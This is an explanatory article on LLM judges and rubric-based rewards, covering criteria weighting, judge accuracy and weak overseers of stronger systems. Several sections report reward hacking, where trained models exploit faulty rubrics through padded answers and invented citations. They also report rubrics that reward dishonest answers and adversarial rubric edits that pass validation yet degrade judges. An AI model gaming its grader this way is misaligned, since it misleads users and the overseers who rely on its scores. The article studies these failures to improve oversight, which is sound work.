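The researchers then fitted weights that predicted each judge's choices. The weights were stable when refitted on different halves of the data, but differed between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Naming six important qualities in a rubric didn't directly control these weights. It made Qwen3.5-4B more accurate but moved its inferred weights further from those that best predicted the reference verdicts. As with people, such weights describe a judge's choices and not the process behind them.

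A fixed rule for combining the answers removes this uncertainty. If a program fails any report with a "No", the checklist answers decide the verdict. Asgari and colleagues could therefore test the effect of removing any check by recalculating verdicts from stored answers, without rerunning the judge. This assumes that the judge would have answered the remaining checks in the same way. In their security reports, 2.1% to 3.5% of answers changed when the same check appeared in a shorter or longer list, about as many as when they ran one list twice. The assumption won't hold for every judge, since *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that the verdict on one criterion can shift with the others judged beside it. Even with a fixed rule, the judge may also answer "Yes" for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

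### From a rubric to a reward

The criteria matter more when the scores are used to train a model. In 2024, OpenAI described an early version of this kind of training, called rule-based rewards. For safety training, its researchers broke the desired reply into short statements that a grader model could mark true or false, such as that a refusal contained a brief apology or that it lectured the user. They then added a weighted sum of these marks to the score from an ordinary reward model.

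Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced later that year for its reasoning models, also teaches the model the written policy. The model first answers with the policy in its prompt and refers to the relevant parts in its reasoning. A judge model selects good examples, and the developers train the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy. They then use reinforcement learning with a judge that can read the policy. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from that judge so that training wouldn't reward reasoning just for looking compliant.

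Many developers now use a separate rubric for each request, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work on medicine and science. One round of training typically goes like this:

1. A person or a model writes weighted criteria for the request. Faults get negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. A judge model says whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program turns the judge's decisions into a score.
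5. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score in step 4 as

R = [Σ wₖgₖ over the merits + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over the faults] / Σ |wₖ|

where gₖ is 1 if the judge finds criterion k in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right medicine, 3 for warning about its main side effect, and −2 for citing a study that doesn't exist. Answer A names the medicine and does nothing else, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Answer B names the medicine, gives the warning and invents a study, which earns it (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. Training on this pair makes answers like B more likely, invented study included.

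Anyone who reads the rubric can find the error and fix it. With a weight of −6 on invented studies, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.57. But the rubric's items also determine what the model learns to produce.

### Half-met criteria and padded answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps throughout training, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria for which Qwen had just begun to receive credit. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

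With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Some rise is expected, since real improvements run out as training goes on. But between steps 200 and 450, the medical model trained with the weaker judge also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations graded with doctors' criteria.

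The most common error, at 36% of 53,447 wrong credits, was to accept an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, a rubric might ask for a diagnosis and the reason for it, and the judge would give credit for the diagnosis alone. This happened even though the grading prompt told the judge to answer "true" only if every part was met. In another 35% of cases, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The better judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with the first kind of error, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

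Better judging doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three expert models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Judge models often favour long answers, which makes their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones stronger evidence that training made the answers worse.

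The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers ran each training setup only once, but they found the same pattern on HealthBench, whose criteria the model hadn't been trained on.

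### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

An incomplete rubric can penalise honesty when a question has no answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 169 requests that pressed for a firm conclusion the supplied documents couldn't support. One asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials, so they couldn't support any probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation of the missing evidence scored 36.

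In the main test, 11 models each wrote rubrics for 150 requests. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible, and a smaller Claude model graded both that answer and a fixed honest one. The rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

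On 45 requests chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but rubrics based on the researchers' notes about what the evidence allowed never failed. Those notes amount to an answer key, so this result shows that a sound rubric is possible, but not that a model could write one unaided. Asking the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested (from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, for example), but only one of the three reductions was clearly more than chance.

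The exact rates depend on which model decides that an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only that model. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment also involved no training. It shows that a capable model can find these weaknesses when it looks for them. Training that rewards high scores may push a model toward the same answers without anyone asking for them.

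### Edits that pass validation

Developers usually test a revised rubric on a benchmark before they adopt it. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that a revision can pass this test and still make the judge less accurate on other data. In the worst case, the revised rubric raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the benchmark from 68.6% to 70.6%, but lowered it on a different set of harmlessness comparisons from 82.6% to 54.7%, the drop of 27.9 percentage points that later papers quote. In the other three pairs of datasets, accuracy fell by 4.6 to 9.5 points.

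Human reviewers and two models compared the revised rubric blind with the original and tended to prefer the revision. In one example, the new wording treated saying as little as possible as safest, so the judge began to favour needless refusals. Two other judge models lost about 20 points with the same rubric, and models trained on the altered verdicts also gave worse answers.

But the researchers had searched for harmful revisions, using a sample of the comparisons they wanted to spoil. When they tuned a rubric only to do well on the benchmark, as an honest developer would, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.0% on the harmlessness set and fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points on the other three sets. The 27.9 points therefore measure what someone with bad intentions could do and are a poor estimate of the risk from routine editing.

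In the worst case, the usual precautions helped little. A majority vote among three judges reduced the loss only from 27.9 points to 25.7, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark didn't reduce it at all. A developer would do better to test on examples from the setting where the judge will work, because the loss appeared there.

### Hidden, frozen and changing criteria

Developers can detect gaming, though not prevent it, by keeping some criteria out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria this way and found a decline that the training score had not shown. Hidden criteria lose their value if developers keep adjusting the training until the hidden score improves, because those criteria then become a target too.

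*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. However, if all criteria have equal weight and an equal chance of being dropped, an answer that meets seven of ten still scores 0.7 on average. Meeting a faulty criterion therefore still raises the average score, so any benefit has to come from making it harder for the model to fit one particular list. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly criticizes methods of this kind for leaving the defects in the rubric, and tries to repair them before training starts.

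Freezing the rubric addresses a different danger, that its meaning will shift between cases or revisions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes RULERS, a system that stores the criteria as a numbered version nobody can alter and makes the judge cite evidence for each score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), which introduced RULERS, found that it agreed more closely with human graders than other methods did in most settings, and that it was less affected by rewording or reordering the criteria. A frozen rubric is easy to audit because everyone can see which version produced a verdict. But when a model is trained against a rubric that never changes, training can continue until the model finds the gaps.

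Some developers therefore update the criteria during training, comparing the model's latest answers with earlier ones and adding rules against new tricks. If answers fill up with irrelevant disclaimers, for instance, the next version of the criteria can penalise them. It is still unclear whether updating keeps pace with gaming, and Mahmoud and colleagues list it among the remedies still to be tested on the failures they found. Updating also makes scores from different stages hard to compare. If a model writes the updates without labelled examples, it may add its own preferences, as the reviewers in Asgari and colleagues' security experiment did.

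A developer can also stop training before the gaming outweighs the gains, but the training score won't show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, that score was still rising at or near the end, long after the expert models' scores had peaked. They found a warning sign that can be measured from the trained model alone. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank while the model was learning what the rubric asked for, and in every run it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the expert models' peak. This measure can't reveal faults that the rubric omits, because it tracks only how well the model has absorbed the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026)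 studies such warning signs under controlled conditions by planting a known bias in the judge, which makes it possible to tell when a model begins to exploit that bias.

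## Why weaker judges might gain most

A weak judge makes more errors than a strong one, so written criteria have more errors to correct. How many they correct depends on why the judge is weak. The instructor with the two bridge reports might be weak for any of three reasons. If she is inconsistent, she may give a report an 8 on Monday and the same report a 5 on Friday. If she doesn't know what matters, she may grade consistently but never think of maintenance costs. If she can't apply a standard she knows, she may have "counts all the costs" on her list and still not notice that maintenance costs are missing, because she has never read a construction budget.

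A fixed rule for combining ratings helps a judge who is inconsistent. A list of criteria from someone better informed helps a judge who doesn't know what matters, but a list she writes herself will probably have the same gaps as her unaided judgment. Neither the rule nor the list helps much if she can't tell whether a report meets a criterion. She then needs training, a reference answer or someone else to check.

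### How much consistency is worth

In the lens model, a judge whose departures from her usual weights are pure noise has a validity of G·R_e·R_s. G is how close her weights are to the best ones, R_e is how predictable the outcome is, and R_s is how consistently she applies her weights. Perfect consistency raises R_s to 1, so it adds

G·R_e·(1 − R_s)

Giving her the best weights without making her more consistent adds (1 − G)·R_e·R_s instead. The table shows both gains when R_e is 0.6.

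| Judge | G | R_s | Validity | Gain from perfect consistency | Gain from the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weights, steady | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Good weights, erratic | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Poor weights, steady | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Poor weights, erratic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Among judges with good weights, the erratic one gains five times as much from consistency as the steady one. But an erratic judge with poor weights gains only 0.09, because she now applies the wrong weights reliably. Correcting both her inconsistency and her weights takes her from 0.09 to 0.60, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

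Strict consistency can also hurt a strong judge's accuracy, because an expert might sometimes do better by departing from her weights. The formula assumes this never happens. In the full lens equation, the term C measures how well those departures track the outcome. A C of about 0.16 is enough to cancel the gain from consistency for the steady judge with good weights, compared with 0.39 for the erratic judge with good weights.

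Failing to apply the criteria reliably lowers R_e, the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of a judge's ratings. If her ratings are so unreliable that R_e is only 0.2, no rule for combining them will raise her accuracy above 0.2.

Yamauchi and colleagues partially tested consistency in two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-70B. They compared the average of five sampled scores with a single score that the model produced by always choosing the most likely next word. When the judges had criteria and a reference answer, averaging raised the correlation with human scores by 0.031 for GPT-4o and 0.048 for Llama. When they had neither, the gains were 0.021 and 0.073. The weaker judge gained more in both cases, as the formula predicts.

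However, the single score was already perfectly repeatable, so the gain can't come only from removing scatter between runs. Averaging also lets a judge that wavers between 4 and 5 give a 4.5. A model that repeats its score exactly can still treat two similar answers differently, which is the kind of inconsistency R_s measures.

### Gains by judge on RubricBench

RubricBench, the set of hard pairs on which the worse answer often looks better, allows a more direct comparison of weak and strong judges. The table lists the seven judges that Zhang and colleagues tested, from least to most accurate without a rubric. The last column shows the net reduction in errors with the human rubric, as a share of each judge's original errors.

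| Judge | No rubric | Gain, self-written rubric | Gain, human rubric | Accuracy, human rubric | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 19.0 | 46.1 | 84.9% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 6.5 | 33.2 | 73.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 3.1 | 31.4 | 82.9% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 4.4 | 32.7 | 84.7% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 1.6 | 28.9 | 85.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 2.4 | 27.3 | 84.2% | 63% |
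| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 3.1 | 25.2 | 82.5% | 59% |

The judges that started lowest gained the most percentage points from both kinds of rubric. But a low starting score on these pairs doesn't necessarily mean a judge is weak. With the human rubric, DeepSeek did as well as the best of the other judges, so it could apply good criteria. Only GPT-4o-mini stayed well behind, and the human rubric removed a smaller share of its errors than of any other judge's.

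DeepSeek's 19-point gain from its own rubrics also came from particular kinds of request. Its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 61.3% on general chat and from 32.3% to 62.9% on following instructions, but barely changed in science and mathematics (56.0% to 55.6%). A judge that picks the better of two answers only 26.5% of the time is choosing the worse one fairly systematically, probably because it looks better. Writing criteria first seems to have reduced this tendency, but it added no knowledge of science.

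Subtraction exaggerates the pattern too. Six of the seven judges finished within three points of one another with the human rubric, and if everyone finishes at the same place, whoever starts lowest must gain most. Even when the scores before and after are completely unrelated, the correlation between the starting score and the gain is

−σ_b / √(σ_b² + σ_a²)

where σ_b and σ_a are the standard deviations of the scores before and after. With equal spreads that comes to −0.71, with no effect of weakness at all.

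Regression to the mean adds to this. A judge that scores badly on one test by chance will usually do better on the next, whatever has changed in between. This may be true of GPT-4o-mini. Its score without a rubric was 16 points higher in the later *Support Vector Rubrics* experiment than in the earlier one, more than twice its gain from writing its own rubric.

A fairer test would sort the judges by accuracy on other material, then measure their gains here. The closest published result is the effect of adding more human criteria. Going from two randomly chosen criteria to eight raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 8.2 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger judge, by 9.9.

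### Cheap judges with an official answer

Supplying a marking standard can make the choice of judge almost irrelevant. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from physics to Chinese. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the official documents once and extracted the marking standard for each question, which consisted of the official answer and the criteria with their levels, where the examiners had published them.

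Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations also graded all the answers three times, along with an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, producing 3,456 grades.

More reasoning raised Luna's marks as a student from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changed the marks judges gave by at most 0.006. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.2% for differences between judges. Six configurations of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much the same grades. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement, was 0.913 for the two cheapest judges and 0.813 for the two most expensive.

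The cheap judges were somewhat inconsistent. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. But the scatter centred on the same mark, so it didn't favour any answer.

To find out which part of the standard was responsible, Lin took twelve of the questions and had the six cheaper judges grade them again with less to go on:

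| What the judge received | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference as long as the official answer stayed. Removing both the criteria and the official answer raised the marks by 7.4% of full marks and made the judges' reasoning effort matter again, with low-effort Luna's marks further from the original grades than high-effort Luna's. The judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question and one civics question, which they could presumably solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread of marks shrank to about a third.

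This clearly shows a supplied standard making up for what a judge doesn't know. It is weaker evidence that criteria are unnecessary, because Lin never removed an official answer while keeping the criteria. The experiment therefore can't show how much the criteria would help on their own for the nine questions that had official answers. The other three questions were essays with detailed criteria but no official answer, and the judges gave them nearly the same marks whatever materials they had.

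No human graded these answers either. The judges passed two basic checks, giving the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers at least 0.9 in 285 of 288 gradings. For answers between those extremes, the study measures only whether judges agree, and judge models can agree on a wrong mark. In five cases where one judge was confidently wrong, Rao and Callison-Burch found that all five of their judges had given the same top mark for coherence, one level above the human label. The "cheap" judges were also capable models by older standards, and Lin notes that much weaker ones might not be able to do the task.

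### Criteria or a reference answer

Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria and the reference answer separately, and compared the results with human scores:

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.025 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 | 0.036 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.141 |

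The weaker judge, Llama, gained 0.295 from having both, and the stronger one gained 0.179. With a full standard, Llama almost caught up. This is better evidence than RubricBench that weaker judges gain more, because the researchers didn't select the answers for being misleading and neither judge was near a ceiling, but it still involves only two models.

For both judges, criteria alone worked better than a reference answer alone, which seems to conflict with Lin's result. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. A geography question may have one right answer, and criteria add little once a judge can see that answer. Yamauchi and colleagues used a benchmark of varied open-ended tasks, where a good response can look quite unlike the reference. The measures also differ, since Lin measured only whether judges agreed with one another.

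The two studies do agree about reasoning. Reasoning helped GPT-4o when it had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but when it had both, reasoning barely changed its correlation with people (0.664 without reasoning, 0.666 with it). Reasoning helps a judge work out what a good answer would be, and criteria and a reference answer already provide most of that information.

Criteria that described only the lowest and highest marks on the five-point scale worked about as well as criteria that described all five. Anyone writing a rubric by hand can therefore skip the tedious work of describing the middle three.

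### How much detail a weak judge can use

Detailed instructions sometimes add very little. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) gave judge models three prompts of increasing detail. The first asked for a quality rating from 1 to 5, the second named a criterion such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described each score. The study covered 34 criteria from eight collections of human ratings, without reference answers. The table shows how the models' ratings correlated with the human ratings.

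| Judge | Quality in general | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

When the prompt already named the criterion, adding the full rubric did not improve GPT-4's agreement with people. It raised agreement by 0.05 to 0.06 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the two small general-purpose models, and lowered it for Phi-3. The small models therefore tended to gain more, but not enough to match GPT-4. Even with the full rubric, Llama 3 8B agreed with people less than GPT-4 did when its prompt asked only for a quality rating.

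Small models may also have information that they can't turn into a rating. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A score calculated from Mistral's perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.324 with the human ratings, slightly higher than that of the ratings Mistral gave with a full rubric.

These rubrics mostly defined familiar qualities such as fluency and coherence, which hardly need explaining to a large model. Yamauchi and colleagues' criteria described what a good answer to a particular task would contain, which may be why they helped so much more. Even in Murugadoss and colleagues' study, detail helped when a general request for "quality" didn't mention what was being judged. For harmlessness, the average correlation was 0.486 with the general prompt, 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion, and 0.928 with the full rubric.

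In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) varied how specific the criteria were, using medical questions and Qwen models of several sizes as judges. The judges used either no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by groups of similar questions, or criteria that physicians had written for the individual question. The question-specific criteria were consistently the best at distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The general criteria often produced ties because both responses satisfied them.

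The test was rather easy, since a model had written the bad responses to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. An answer about labour pains that meets the criteria for a question about diabetes will fail any checklist specific to the labour pains question. Judges without a rubric also gave a single score, while the others checked criteria one at a time. The researchers compare levels of detail and do not claim that small judges gained more than large ones.

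### Criteria that a weak judge writes for itself

Dhole and Agichtein then asked Qwen3-14B to write rubrics for the medical questions without examples. The scoring in these rubrics was faulty. When a separate judge used them to score physicians' responses, the average was −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

One rubric they print shows how this could happen. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen wrote five desirable items worth 17 points in total, such as recommending transfer to a hospital with a surgical unit, and five items about what to avoid, with penalties that also total 17. But it worded the penalised items as good behaviour, so an answer loses five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management" and four if it doesn't play down the urgency. An answer that meets all ten items therefore scores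 0, while one that recommends everything useful and also does everything dangerous scores the full 17.

The rubric was also vague. It lacked details that the physicians had included, such as working with the staff at the post while waiting for an ambulance.

The researchers improved Qwen's rubrics by first giving it physicians' rubrics for similar questions. The rank correlation between scores from Qwen's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. The share of physicians' criteria that Qwen's rubrics missed fell from 56% to 41%, though the new rubrics were more repetitive. Rubrics from earlier cases can therefore give a weak judge part of an expert's standard, without an expert having to write a rubric for each new case.

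*Aligning Autoresearch* suggests that strong models have trouble here too. It compares sections of scientific papers written by human experts with versions written by leading models. Two strong judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons. They preferred it every time when they used rubrics from a prompt that GPT-5.6 had devised. Those rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded a section that crammed in the whole paper and penalised the human's version for leaving things out.

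*Aligning Autoresearch* then used examples of expert writing to revise the instructions for writing rubrics, keeping revisions that raised the human's score relative to the model's. On held-out papers, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 were able to revise the instructions so that the human scored higher, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

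### Differences that a weak grader can't see

With good criteria, a cheap judge may do as well as an expensive one if each item is easy to check. Asgari and colleagues found that Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus gave the same answers to 97% to 98% of the individual checks on their security reports. Without a rubric, Haiku passed 83% of the reports that left out a planted weakness, Sonnet passed 100% and Opus passed 75%. With the hand-written checks, all three caught every planted flaw. Opus, the strongest judge, gained least, but still gained a lot, because without the rubric nobody had told it to look for omissions.

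Checking whether an argument is valid takes more skill than checking whether a report mentions a payroll folder. "Is the logic correct?" is a good criterion, but a judge that can't follow the logic can't use it. In Murugadoss and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings of logical correctness correlated with people's at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 regularly gave low marks to answers with faulty logic, while the other models tended to rate them very good.

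Capable models have the same problem on harder items. On the hard part of *RubricEval*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a balanced accuracy of about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked those items because judges disagreed about them, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models do on ordinary ones.

The most telling case comes from *Aligning Autoresearch*, which gave judges of different strength its improved rubrics, tuned to favour the human text. The stronger judges preferred the human's stories and Wikipedia sections to the model's. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, preferred the model's, by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia sections. Given how the rubrics were tuned, the weakest judge's preference is much more surprising than the stronger judges'. On sections of scientific papers, all the judges favoured the human's, so the weakest judge's failure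 to prefer the human text depends on the kind of writing.

Scoring against a rubric may hide differences that a direct comparison would reveal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs constructed at different levels of quality. Human annotators preferred the better output in 66.9% of direct comparisons. When annotators or a model scored outputs against a rubric, the scores distinguished the levels beyond what chance could explain in only one pairing. Every model did better at comparing than at scoring. A weak judge may be able to tell which of two answers is better even when it can't tell how good either one is.

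### Novices and experts

Among people, decision aids often help beginners most. In a 2020 study by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed skin lesions from photographs with and without suggestions from an AI system, and the least experienced clinicians gained the most. But when the researchers made the system give wrong suggestions, clinicians at every level of experience got worse.

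Experts may gain less from an aid because they already know what it contains, or because they ignore it. In a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, participants judged which baseball players had won an award, with a useful rule to help them. Those who knew a lot about baseball used the rule less, were more confident and got fewer right than those who knew a moderate amount. In terms of the lens model, they acted as if their departures from the rule had a high C, but C was not high.

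Guidance can also hinder experts. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller taught apprentices to read electrical wiring diagrams. As beginners, the apprentices learned more when the diagram included written explanations, but as they gained experience, they came to learn more from the diagram alone. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that beginners need the guidance to make sense of the material, while experts have to spend effort reconciling it with what they already know.

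Most of these experiments measured how much people learned, not how well they judged, so applying the idea to rubrics is partly an analogy. It suggests that an experienced essay marker might do worse if she had to follow a beginner's step-by-step guide, but it doesn't suggest the same of a short list of reminders.

There is no clear evidence that written criteria help weaker judge models but hinder stronger ones. When models judged whether a reply in a conversation was well grounded in the available facts, the full rubric lowered correlation with people for both GPT-4 (from 0.365 to 0.318) and the much smaller Llama 3 8B (from 0.226 to 0.180). On RubricBench, even the judge with the best starting score gained 25 points from human criteria. Strong models have lost accuracy with rubrics they wrote themselves, but poor rubrics are a simpler explanation for this than the models' expertise.

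### Weak overseers of stronger systems

As AI systems improve, people and older models increasingly have to check work that they couldn't have produced. Such an overseer can have all three weaknesses at once. A simple model shows which of them a written standard can repair. Suppose that a piece of work has one serious flaw. The chance of catching it is

L × D

where L is the chance that the list contains a criterion for that flaw, and D is the chance that the judge notices the flaw when the list tells her to look. A supplied list that covers everything raises L to 1.

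| Judge | L, own list | D | Caught with own list | Caught with supplied list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
| Doesn't know what matters | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27% | 90% | 63 points |
| Can't check it either | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6% | 20% | 14 points |

The figures are invented, but the pattern fits the experiments. A supplied standard helps greatly when the judge only needs to know where to look. An overseer who also can't check the work gains less than the strong judge does. If she writes the list herself, it will have the same gaps as her knowledge, and a neat rubric may make those gaps harder to notice. The medical students whose list lacked the right diagnosis still became more confident.

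The difficulty is finding someone to supply the standard. Lin's judges had official answers because examiners had already solved the problems, but there are no official answers for a new scientific result or a large piece of unfamiliar software. A developer could ask a stronger model to write the criteria, and Kawabata and Sugawara found that rubrics from a larger model improved small judges. However, if the stronger model is the one under supervision, or a closely related model, its mistakes and preferences can enter the standard, and an overseer who could recognise those mistakes would need less help.

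Standards from outside the supervised system, such as experts' rubrics for similar cases or examples of excellent human work, are safer. They can also be reused without taking more of an expert's time. But they are based on the kind of work people have done before, so they may not fit if a stronger system produces something new.

Raising D usually means changing what the overseer has to check. Few people can tell by reading whether a long program is correct, but anyone can see whether it passes a set of tests. A developer can also require a report to quote the passage that supports each claim, so that the overseer compares two short texts instead of judging the whole argument. If no such substitute exists, it is better to mark the criterion "not checked" than to let the judge guess, because a guessed "Yes" looks the same as one based on a check.

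Anyone relying on a weak judge can measure D by planting the kinds of flaws that matter and counting how many the judge catches when given the criterion. Easy tests aren't enough. Lin's judges almost always recognised an empty sheet and an official answer, yet gave six models' essays nearly the same marks. Without human graders, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't detect the difference. Testing the judges on essays that experts had already ranked would have settled the question.
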